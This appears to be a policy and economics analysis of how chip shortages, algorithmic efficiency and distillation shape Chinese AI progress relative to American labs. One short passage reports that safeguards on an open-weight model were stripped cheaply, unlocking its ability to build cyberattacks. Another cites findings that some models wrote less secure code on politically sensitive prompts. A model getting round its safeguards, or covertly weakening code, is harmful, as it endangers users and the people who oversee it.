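A shortage of chips probably slows Chinese research, mainly at the companies that train the largest models. Researchers can try many new ideas on a handful of chips, but they need far more to learn whether an idea still works in a large model. Chinese companies expect delays, though the shortage is only one of the causes. The shortage would matter much more if AI models took over the research, because the country with more chips could then run more of them.

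### What researchers use chips for

Suppose an engineer has an idea for a better way to adjust a model's parameters during training. The engineer first trains a very small model with and without the change. If the change helps, the engineer repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because some improvements shrink or vanish as models grow. The change also has to work alongside everyone else's changes. Many of these runs fail, and someone has to test the models from those that succeed. A company runs many such experiments before it starts the final training run, which produces the model it releases.

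The most detailed public record of this process comes from Olmo 3, a family of models built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million H100 chip-hours, of which 82% went to development and the rest to the final runs. In an earlier project that focused on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, development took about half.

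The rise came from the stages after pretraining. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining but over 90% in every later stage. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own account, the theory behind these later stages is weaker, so the team had to run each one several times to find good settings. The last reinforcement learning runs for the larger model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of them to instability.

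In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Olmo's reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. For the larger model, generating these attempts used 87% of the energy in its later training stages, while the chips that updated the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time. Generating attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers, so a chip that is good at inference, such as Nvidia's H20, can be more useful for this research than its calculation speed suggests.

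Frontier labs don't publish such records. The best estimate for one of them is Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024, which starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. According to the reports, training cost $3 billion, and that year's share of a research cost spread over several years was $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and the total for research and development to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total, based on the likely number of chips, the length of each run and the rental price.

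In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) did the same for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
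| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages have wide margins of error. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments probably get fewer calculations per dollar than final training runs because chips sit idle between experiments. But these problems are unlikely to change the main result. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much on compute outside final training runs as the two Chinese companies did together.

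A chip shortage is likely to reduce experiments the most. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research compute for the final training run and 90% for the experiments before it. If it loses half its chips but still wants to train a model of the same size in the same time, it has 40% of its original compute left for experiments, a cut of more than half. It could instead train a smaller model or take longer.

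A follower may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leader what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

### Do new methods need many chips?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the best-known study that plays down the need for chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods. The study lists 36 pretraining methods used in the leading open-weight models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett estimated the number of operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

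About half of the methods could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. The experiments that produced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which one H100 could do in a little over a day. Barnett concluded that American export controls were unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in improving their algorithms.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Barnett acknowledges that the estimates leave out failed experiments, the later work that showed each method still helped in a large model, reinforcement learning, and everything that companies like OpenAI keep secret. Half of the methods also could not have been developed under the limit, at least with the experiments their inventors ran, and some of those may be essential.

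The requirements are growing too. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew by about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the first section, such a cluster would need about a month to run the experiments behind one method. China as a whole has far more chips than that, so the shortage would limit how many experiments of this size a laboratory could run at once, but wouldn't prevent any single one.

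In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much individual methods improved training efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. Even with published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

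Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. As a model gets more compute, its prediction error falls roughly as

error above the minimum = k × compute^(−a)

where k and a depend on the method. If a new method only lowers k, it saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If it raises a, the saving grows with size. The transformer seems to have raised a, compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, and to reach a stricter one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the size of leading models in 2023, the switch to the transformer would have been worth a factor of about 350.

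This last figure is a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and a small error in *a* changes the result greatly. The study also stops at 2023 and doesn't test data selection or reinforcement learning. Its reconstructed total of about 3,400 is still well short of 22,000.

If the finding is roughly right, a country short of chips gains less from the same published method because it trains smaller models. It may also overlook good methods, since a change that would greatly improve a large model can look minor, or even harmful, in a small one.

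The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Google's researchers invented the transformer with very little compute, but its value became clear only in much larger models. A shortage of chips therefore hinders researchers less in coming up with ideas than in finding out which ones matter.

University research is mostly at the cheap end of this range. *Olmo 3* prices an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, eight of them would cost about $140,000 for a year, which a good research grant could cover. Developing Olmo 3 would have cost nearly $17 million, not counting the training data that the team generated on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Few university groups in either country could afford that. But most AI papers don't need many chips, which helps explain how China can publish more papers than the United States with far fewer chips.

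Another way to study the question is to ask whether extra researchers can replace missing chips. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula such as

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a higher ρ means that one input can more easily replace the other. Take two countries with equally many researchers, one with a fifth of the other's compute, which is roughly China's position if its total includes rented chips. If ρ is 0.5, the country with less compute produces 52% as much research as the other. If ρ is −1, so that each input is of little use without the other, it produces 33%.

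Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two could replace each other fairly well. In a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier models, they were complements, meaning that extra researchers were little help without extra compute. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, which nobody outside the companies knows.

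### What Chinese companies report

Chinese AI executives, including the head of DeepSeek, have complained about chips for years. He blamed the bans rather than a lack of money. In early 2026 Tang Jie of Z.ai was quoted as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening" (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026), but he was talking about AI in general and didn't blame chips specifically.

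The most specific report so far appeared a week after the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

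The estimate is plausible. A project that needs a fixed amount of computation takes twice as long with half the chips, as would happen if a company rented half its compute abroad and lost access to it. Chinese companies as a whole rent a little over a third of their compute abroad, so by the same calculation, losing it would stretch a six-month project to nine and a half months.

But it is a forecast about a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. Chinese companies can still rent small clusters abroad, apply for licences through their suppliers, or use data centres in the United States. A release schedule is also an imperfect measure of research, because a company may hold back a finished model until it has enough chips to serve customers.

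Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has been delayed, possibly for several reasons. The company had planned to release it in November 2026 but hadn't done so by the 26th. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, so it might have taken longer even with plenty of chips. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

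A lack of money also slows Chinese research. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that both export controls and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

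The best evidence against a serious slowdown is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot had apparently come within a few months of the frontier despite being badly short of chips.

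The extent of Moonshot's chip shortage is disputed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged in a post that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling an Anthropic model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews story, presents the chip allegation as fact in its headline but cites only Kratsios's post as evidence. If he is right about the chips, K3 mainly shows what Chinese researchers can do with the best American hardware.

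Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). A successful model can therefore make the research shortage worse, because chips used to serve customers are unavailable for experiments.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady margin, possibly because a follower can learn from whoever is ahead and so needs less research of its own to stay the same distance behind. Epoch AI suggests another reason, that the compute gap itself may not have changed much until recently. Some people take the steady margin as a sign that the chip shortage hardly matters, but under either explanation China might have progressed faster with more chips.

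### When models do the research

So far chips have mostly been a tool for human researchers, but they could also run AI models that do the research. Any company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model that writes code, designs experiments and interprets the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalises this idea by treating compute as a source of research labour. A more efficient model does more work per chip, and a more capable one can take over tasks that only people could do before.

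If AI models take on research work, a shortage of chips would weaken one of China's main advantages, its larger number of researchers. In Carnegie's 2025 sample of conference authors, about 120 worked in China for every 100 in the United States. If AI models added the work of another 100 researchers on the American side, China would gain 20 with equally good models and a fifth of the compute. The United States would then have the equivalent of 200 researchers and China 140.

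AI models already do a substantial part of the work at American labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one survey, they estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. A model from April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

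Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. In an experiment from early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. But nearly all the recent evidence suggests that AI helps, and the models have improved since these figures were collected.

Anthropic and others argue that a lead in AI could be decisive because better models do better research, which produces still better models. If this process speeds up, even a short delay could leave a country far behind. Researchers have estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the leader's algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as those of a country six months behind. If efficiency instead doubled every month, they would be 64 times as efficient. The leader could also keep its best models for its own research, leaving its rival to work with older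 ones.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests of AI
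- the number of points that models gain per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency (a growth of 1% counts as 0.01), which they put at about 6.5

The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026. If its engineers became four times as productive over that period, each point made them about 9% more productive.

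By this estimate the feedback was too weak to sustain itself, but it would still more than double an initial improvement. Multiplying the three quantities gives about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would weaken the feedback, but they also think the value of each point is rising, which would strengthen it.

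Other estimates are more favourable to an acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a study of three areas of AI research in which the first quantity was between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all of the research, a value above 1 could be enough for progress to keep speeding up. But the paper notes that this probably fails if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle whether they do.

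People who expect gradual effects, such as Jensen Huang, can point to several such bottlenecks. If coding took half of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would go only twice as fast. The other half might go to waiting for experiments to finish, or to decisions that still need people. AI could also become very good at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but improve more slowly at everything else. The American lead in chips also depends on new data centres, which face growing opposition. Local protests helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

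The evidence currently favours gradual effects, though less clearly than it did a year ago. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It considers the full form, in which models build their successors without human help, not yet possible but perhaps near. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that a model would be capable of this by the end of 2028.

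The argument about bottlenecks is only partly reassuring for China, because the United States has the advantage whether or not experiments are the bottleneck. Research will depend on who has the chips to run experiments if they are, or to run the AI researchers if they aren't. Gradual progress would still give China time to build more chips of its own and to learn from American advances before the next ones arrive.

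## Can better methods make up for fewer chips?

Better methods can make up for part of China's chip shortage, but probably not all. Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, which helps explain why Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years. But American companies use most of the same methods, so efficiency alone does little to close the gap.

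### Effective compute

Researchers often combine chips and methods into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, compared with an older method. If this year's method is four times as efficient as last year's, a training run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ operations a year ago. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

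Suppose that efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and that one country has R times as much compute as another. If the country with less compute never gets another chip, it can match what its rival does today after

years = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At g = 3, a gap of 7x, roughly the current ratio between compute in the United States and compute in China, takes ln 7 / ln 3, or about 1.8 years. A gap of 12x, which Rhodium Group projects for 2027 if Washington strictly enforces its controls, takes about 2.3 years.

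The value of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about 3, using the falling prices of open models. Newer estimates tend to be higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and one way of averaging the results gave 60. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature and gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

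| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Time to offset a 7x gap | Time to offset a 12x gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 3 (older estimates) | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10 months | 13 months |
| 50 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 6 months | 8 months |

All of these numbers are doubtful. If efficiency rose 10x a year, DeepSeek's V3 model would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't very different. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the improvement. Some of the statistical estimates also assume that every laboratory is equally efficient at any given time, so we can't use them to tell whether Chinese laboratories are improving faster than American ones.

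### What happens when both sides use the same method

By the time China reaches today's American level, the American level will have risen. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one, and both start with an efficiency of 1. If a laboratory in Beijing publishes a method that triples efficiency and everyone adopts it, the United States will have 21 units of effective compute and China will have 3, so the gap will still be 7x.

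The gap narrows only if Chinese efficiency grows faster than American efficiency. If Chinese efficiency quadrupled every year while American efficiency tripled, China would need nearly seven years to offset a 7x gap (ln 7 / ln (4/3)).

Chinese companies could gain that kind of advantage by inventing better methods and keeping them secret, or by finding methods that help only on the chips they have. They may be more willing to try untested methods, because a failed training run costs them less. But Epoch AI doubts that they innovate faster overall. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks distillation better explains how companies with little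 compute keep up, and guesses that it could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

The formula for effective compute also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer saves proportionally more in larger models. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that the gain from switching to the transformer grew about fourfold with 30 times as much compute. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a developer with seven times its rival's compute would gain about 2.3 times as much from the switch. Sharing the method would then widen the gap in effective compute from 7x to about 16x.

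The later improvements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size, though they tested only very small models. The assumption that gains are equal at every size therefore seems reasonable for many small refinements but wrong for at least one very large advance. Nobody has tested it properly for better data or reinforcement learning, which probably account for much of the recent progress.

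### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese company doing more with fewer chips. In December 2024 it released V3, and a month later R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to matching OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

One of DeepSeek's main savings comes from sparse expert layers. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token, alongside one that is always on. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb from the first section the main run took

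6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken 18 times as many calculations. But the model would also have performed better, so the real saving is much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies of about a twofold saving for equal performance. The chips also still have to store all the parameters.

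While a model writes an answer, the chips store data about every earlier token so that they don't have to process the whole text again. DeepSeek also saves memory by compressing this data, so each chip can serve more users at once. Judging by the published designs, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about 516. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would therefore take up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip that holds 80. Compression does little for pretraining, but it helps with reinforcement learning, where chips spend most of their time generating text.

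DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were more usual. Nvidia's chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which also take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision and scaled the numbers in small blocks. In its tests, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Training as a whole speeds up by at most a factor of two. DeepSeek's figures imply that each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the rate assumed for an H100 in the first section. The chips probably spent much of their time exchanging data.

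More recent work has aimed to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, ordinarily compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons. In September 2025 DeepSeek released a version of V3 that uses a simpler calculation to pick out 2,048 earlier tokens and does the full calculation only for those. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says that Chinese laboratories have cut the complexity of these calculations "by an order of magnitude" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

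### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. This figure is the rental value of the chips for the final training run, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, but many people took it as the cost of building the model. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the modified H100s that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and took about two months.

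According to the technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips, which together with their servers probably cost more than ten times the figure. At the companies in the previous section, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, V3 would have taken roughly $25 million to $58 million of compute in all, including experiments. That is still far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, though OpenAI's spending covered many models.

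In September 2026, three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models, and that this let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", as Osmonbekov reports.

DeepSeek's later models are cheap and good, but they aren't at the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. It scored 97% on one mathematics test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a private test that involves rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the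 closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests.

Low prices have brought DeepSeek many users. In the last week of November 2026, one of its smaller models handled 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026). This was about 40% of the service's traffic. OpenRouter doesn't count requests that customers send directly to a developer, so its figures are a poor guide to the whole market. Still, efficient methods can win customers for a company that can't match the best models.

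### Did the chip controls cause these innovations?

Burke thinks better methods did make up for fewer chips, at least in part. In Burke's account, Chinese laboratories looked for an efficient form of attention because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first "just" used more compute on an inefficient one.

The clearest support comes from DeepSeek's work with the H800, whose connections to other chips were less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek wrote special code to exchange data while the chips were calculating, and limited how many servers each token's experts could be spread across. It would have had much less reason to do this with H100s. These methods can also narrow the compute gap, since they help H100 owners less.

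The broader claim is harder to defend, because most of the underlying ideas came from companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers published a language model with sparse expert layers in 2017 and a way to reduce the memory attention uses in 2019. Nvidia built support for 8-bit training into the H100. DeepSeek improved on all of this, and its method of compressing memory was new, but American companies also wanted to solve the same problems.

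American companies also have strong reasons to save compute. A method that saved 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 would have been worth about $500 million, more than three times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. The French company Mistral released a well-known sparse expert model in December 2023, although it could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford. Small budgets, like export controls, can apparently encourage efficiency.

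Chinese companies' openness may also have helped. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits China's open ecosystem with letting its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. When one company publishes a method, its Chinese competitors don't have to use scarce chips to rediscover it.

The controls probably pushed DeepSeek to work harder on efficiency than it otherwise would have. There isn't good evidence that they made Chinese research better overall. A company that spends months working around slow connections between chips has less time for other research, and a shortage of chips limits the experiments it can run to find out which new methods work.

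### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's tests give similar results. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

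In the summer of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% on leading tests in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But K3 did much worse than the best American models in government tests of hacking ability. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while they completed 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Hacking is only one skill, so this doesn't show how far behind K3 was in general.

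The measured gap depends heavily on the test. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index to give more weight to long practical tasks and to draw 60% of the score from questions that are private or have hidden answers. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that the lead of the best model over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The new version is probably more reliable, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. By 30 November, according to 刘, K3.1 Pro was still the best Chinese model, but it ranked eleventh, 18 points behind the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

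Some of this movement may be cyclical. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a pattern in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with a new approach, then developers of open models work it out and close the gap. A small gap in July and a larger one in November would fit that pattern. All these comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that companies keep for themselves.

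A lag of seven or eight months may seem surprisingly short for a country with a seventh of the compute. At g = 3, the formula at the start of this section gave 1.8 years. But that calculation kept the follower's compute fixed. In reality both countries keep adding chips, and worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If each country's compute grows at that rate, the lag is

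years = ln R / ln (2.5 × g)

For a 7x gap, this gives a lag of about 12 months if g is 3 and about seven months if g is 10. If Epoch AI's best guess of 10 is right, Chinese models are about as far behind as we would expect if Chinese companies used the same methods as American ones on a seventh of the compute. If g is only 3, a seven-month lag means an effective gap of about 3x, so Chinese companies must be getting roughly twice as much from each chip as American companies do, through better methods or by learning from American models. This comparison is rough because it uses national totals, and no single company trains on all of a country's chips.

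The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much tighter chip controls could add to the lag. If the compute gap settled at 12x instead of 7x, the lag would grow from seven months to nine at g = 10, or from 12 months to 15 at g = 3. The extra two or three months would matter most if AI models greatly sped up AI research.

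## What AI research do companies share, withhold or copy across the border?

Chinese companies let anyone download most of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers. Companies on both sides keep their training data secret. American businesses and universities now use many Chinese models, and Chinese developers train their own models on the answers of American models they can't download, a practice called distillation. Distillation probably puts Chinese companies several months ahead of where they would otherwise be, but it can't explain most of their progress.

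### What each side publishes

Companies develop most notable models and largely decide for themselves what to publish about them. Luong describes openness as a range. Developers of fully open-source models release the code, training data and weights (the model's parameters), while developers of open-weight models may release little besides the weights. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is fully open, but the leading Chinese models are only open-weight.

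| | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Secret for the best models | Public for most of the best models |
| Size and design | Mostly secret | Public wherever the parameters are |
| Training methods | Some papers, but few details about the best models | Technical reports, often detailed |
| Training data | Secret | Secret |

There are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model that year, closed.

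In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy. OpenAI sells access to its models, and if it published their parameters, any cloud company could sell the same access for less. As for safety, a developer can't recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. Open weights also suit a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own hardware.

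The Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting developers to publish. According to a report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of using cheap exports to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The chairmen also think state money helps Chinese developers charge very little and bear heavy losses. The developers may care more about finding users than about national strategy, but both are reasons to publish.

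China may become less open. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Its draft export controls would give officials more say over open-source releases.

### What a downloader learns

Someone who downloads DeepSeek's V3 gets 671 billion numbers and a short file that describes how they fit together, including the number of layers and experts. With enough chips, that person can run the model without DeepSeek's knowledge, retrain it for a particular job, or study which parts of it respond to which inputs.

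The download doesn't include the training data, the order in which it was used, or the failed experiments. A technical report can describe some of this, but a competitor who wants to build the next model, rather than use this one, still has to assemble the data and find which settings work at a larger size.

Testers also can't tell from the parameters how a model will behave in every situation. They have to try inputs and look at the results, and they can't try them all. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes research, cited by the House chairmen, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The flaw could be deliberate, or it could be a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics.

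People who download a model can also change its behaviour. Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, according to an assessment that the chairmen cite. It came with safeguards, but reducing its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. This is good evidence for the American companies' safety argument, at least for models with dangerous skills.

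### Who uses whose models

Researchers in each country use the other's open models. WIRED analyzed papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found Meta's Llama in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions and Alibaba's Qwen in 63 papers with authors at American ones. A joint paper that used both models would be in both counts. The counts don't show how much a paper relied on the model, which might have been only one of several that the researchers compared.

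Those papers were due in May 2025, so they reflect the models available around the start of that year. Chinese models have since become much more popular. They accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models in the year before the House chairmen's report. By late 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, according to an article on longform.social about Luong's paper. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people.

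American companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb uses customised versions of it for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing for each.

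Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. Customers found out only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. A model can be hard to trace to its origin because a company can retrain and rename it before selling it inside another product.

American developers compete less strongly in open models than in closed ones. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking that the chairmen reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Reflection AI, a newer entrant, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Nvidia gains from open models whoever makes them, because people buy its chips to run them.

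### The House chairmen's warning

The House report appeared on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation led by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because a phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. DoorDash estimated that it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid any Chinese developer, so they had no contract tying them to one. They could still come to depend on a steady supply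 of new Chinese models, especially if American developers stopped making cheap models.

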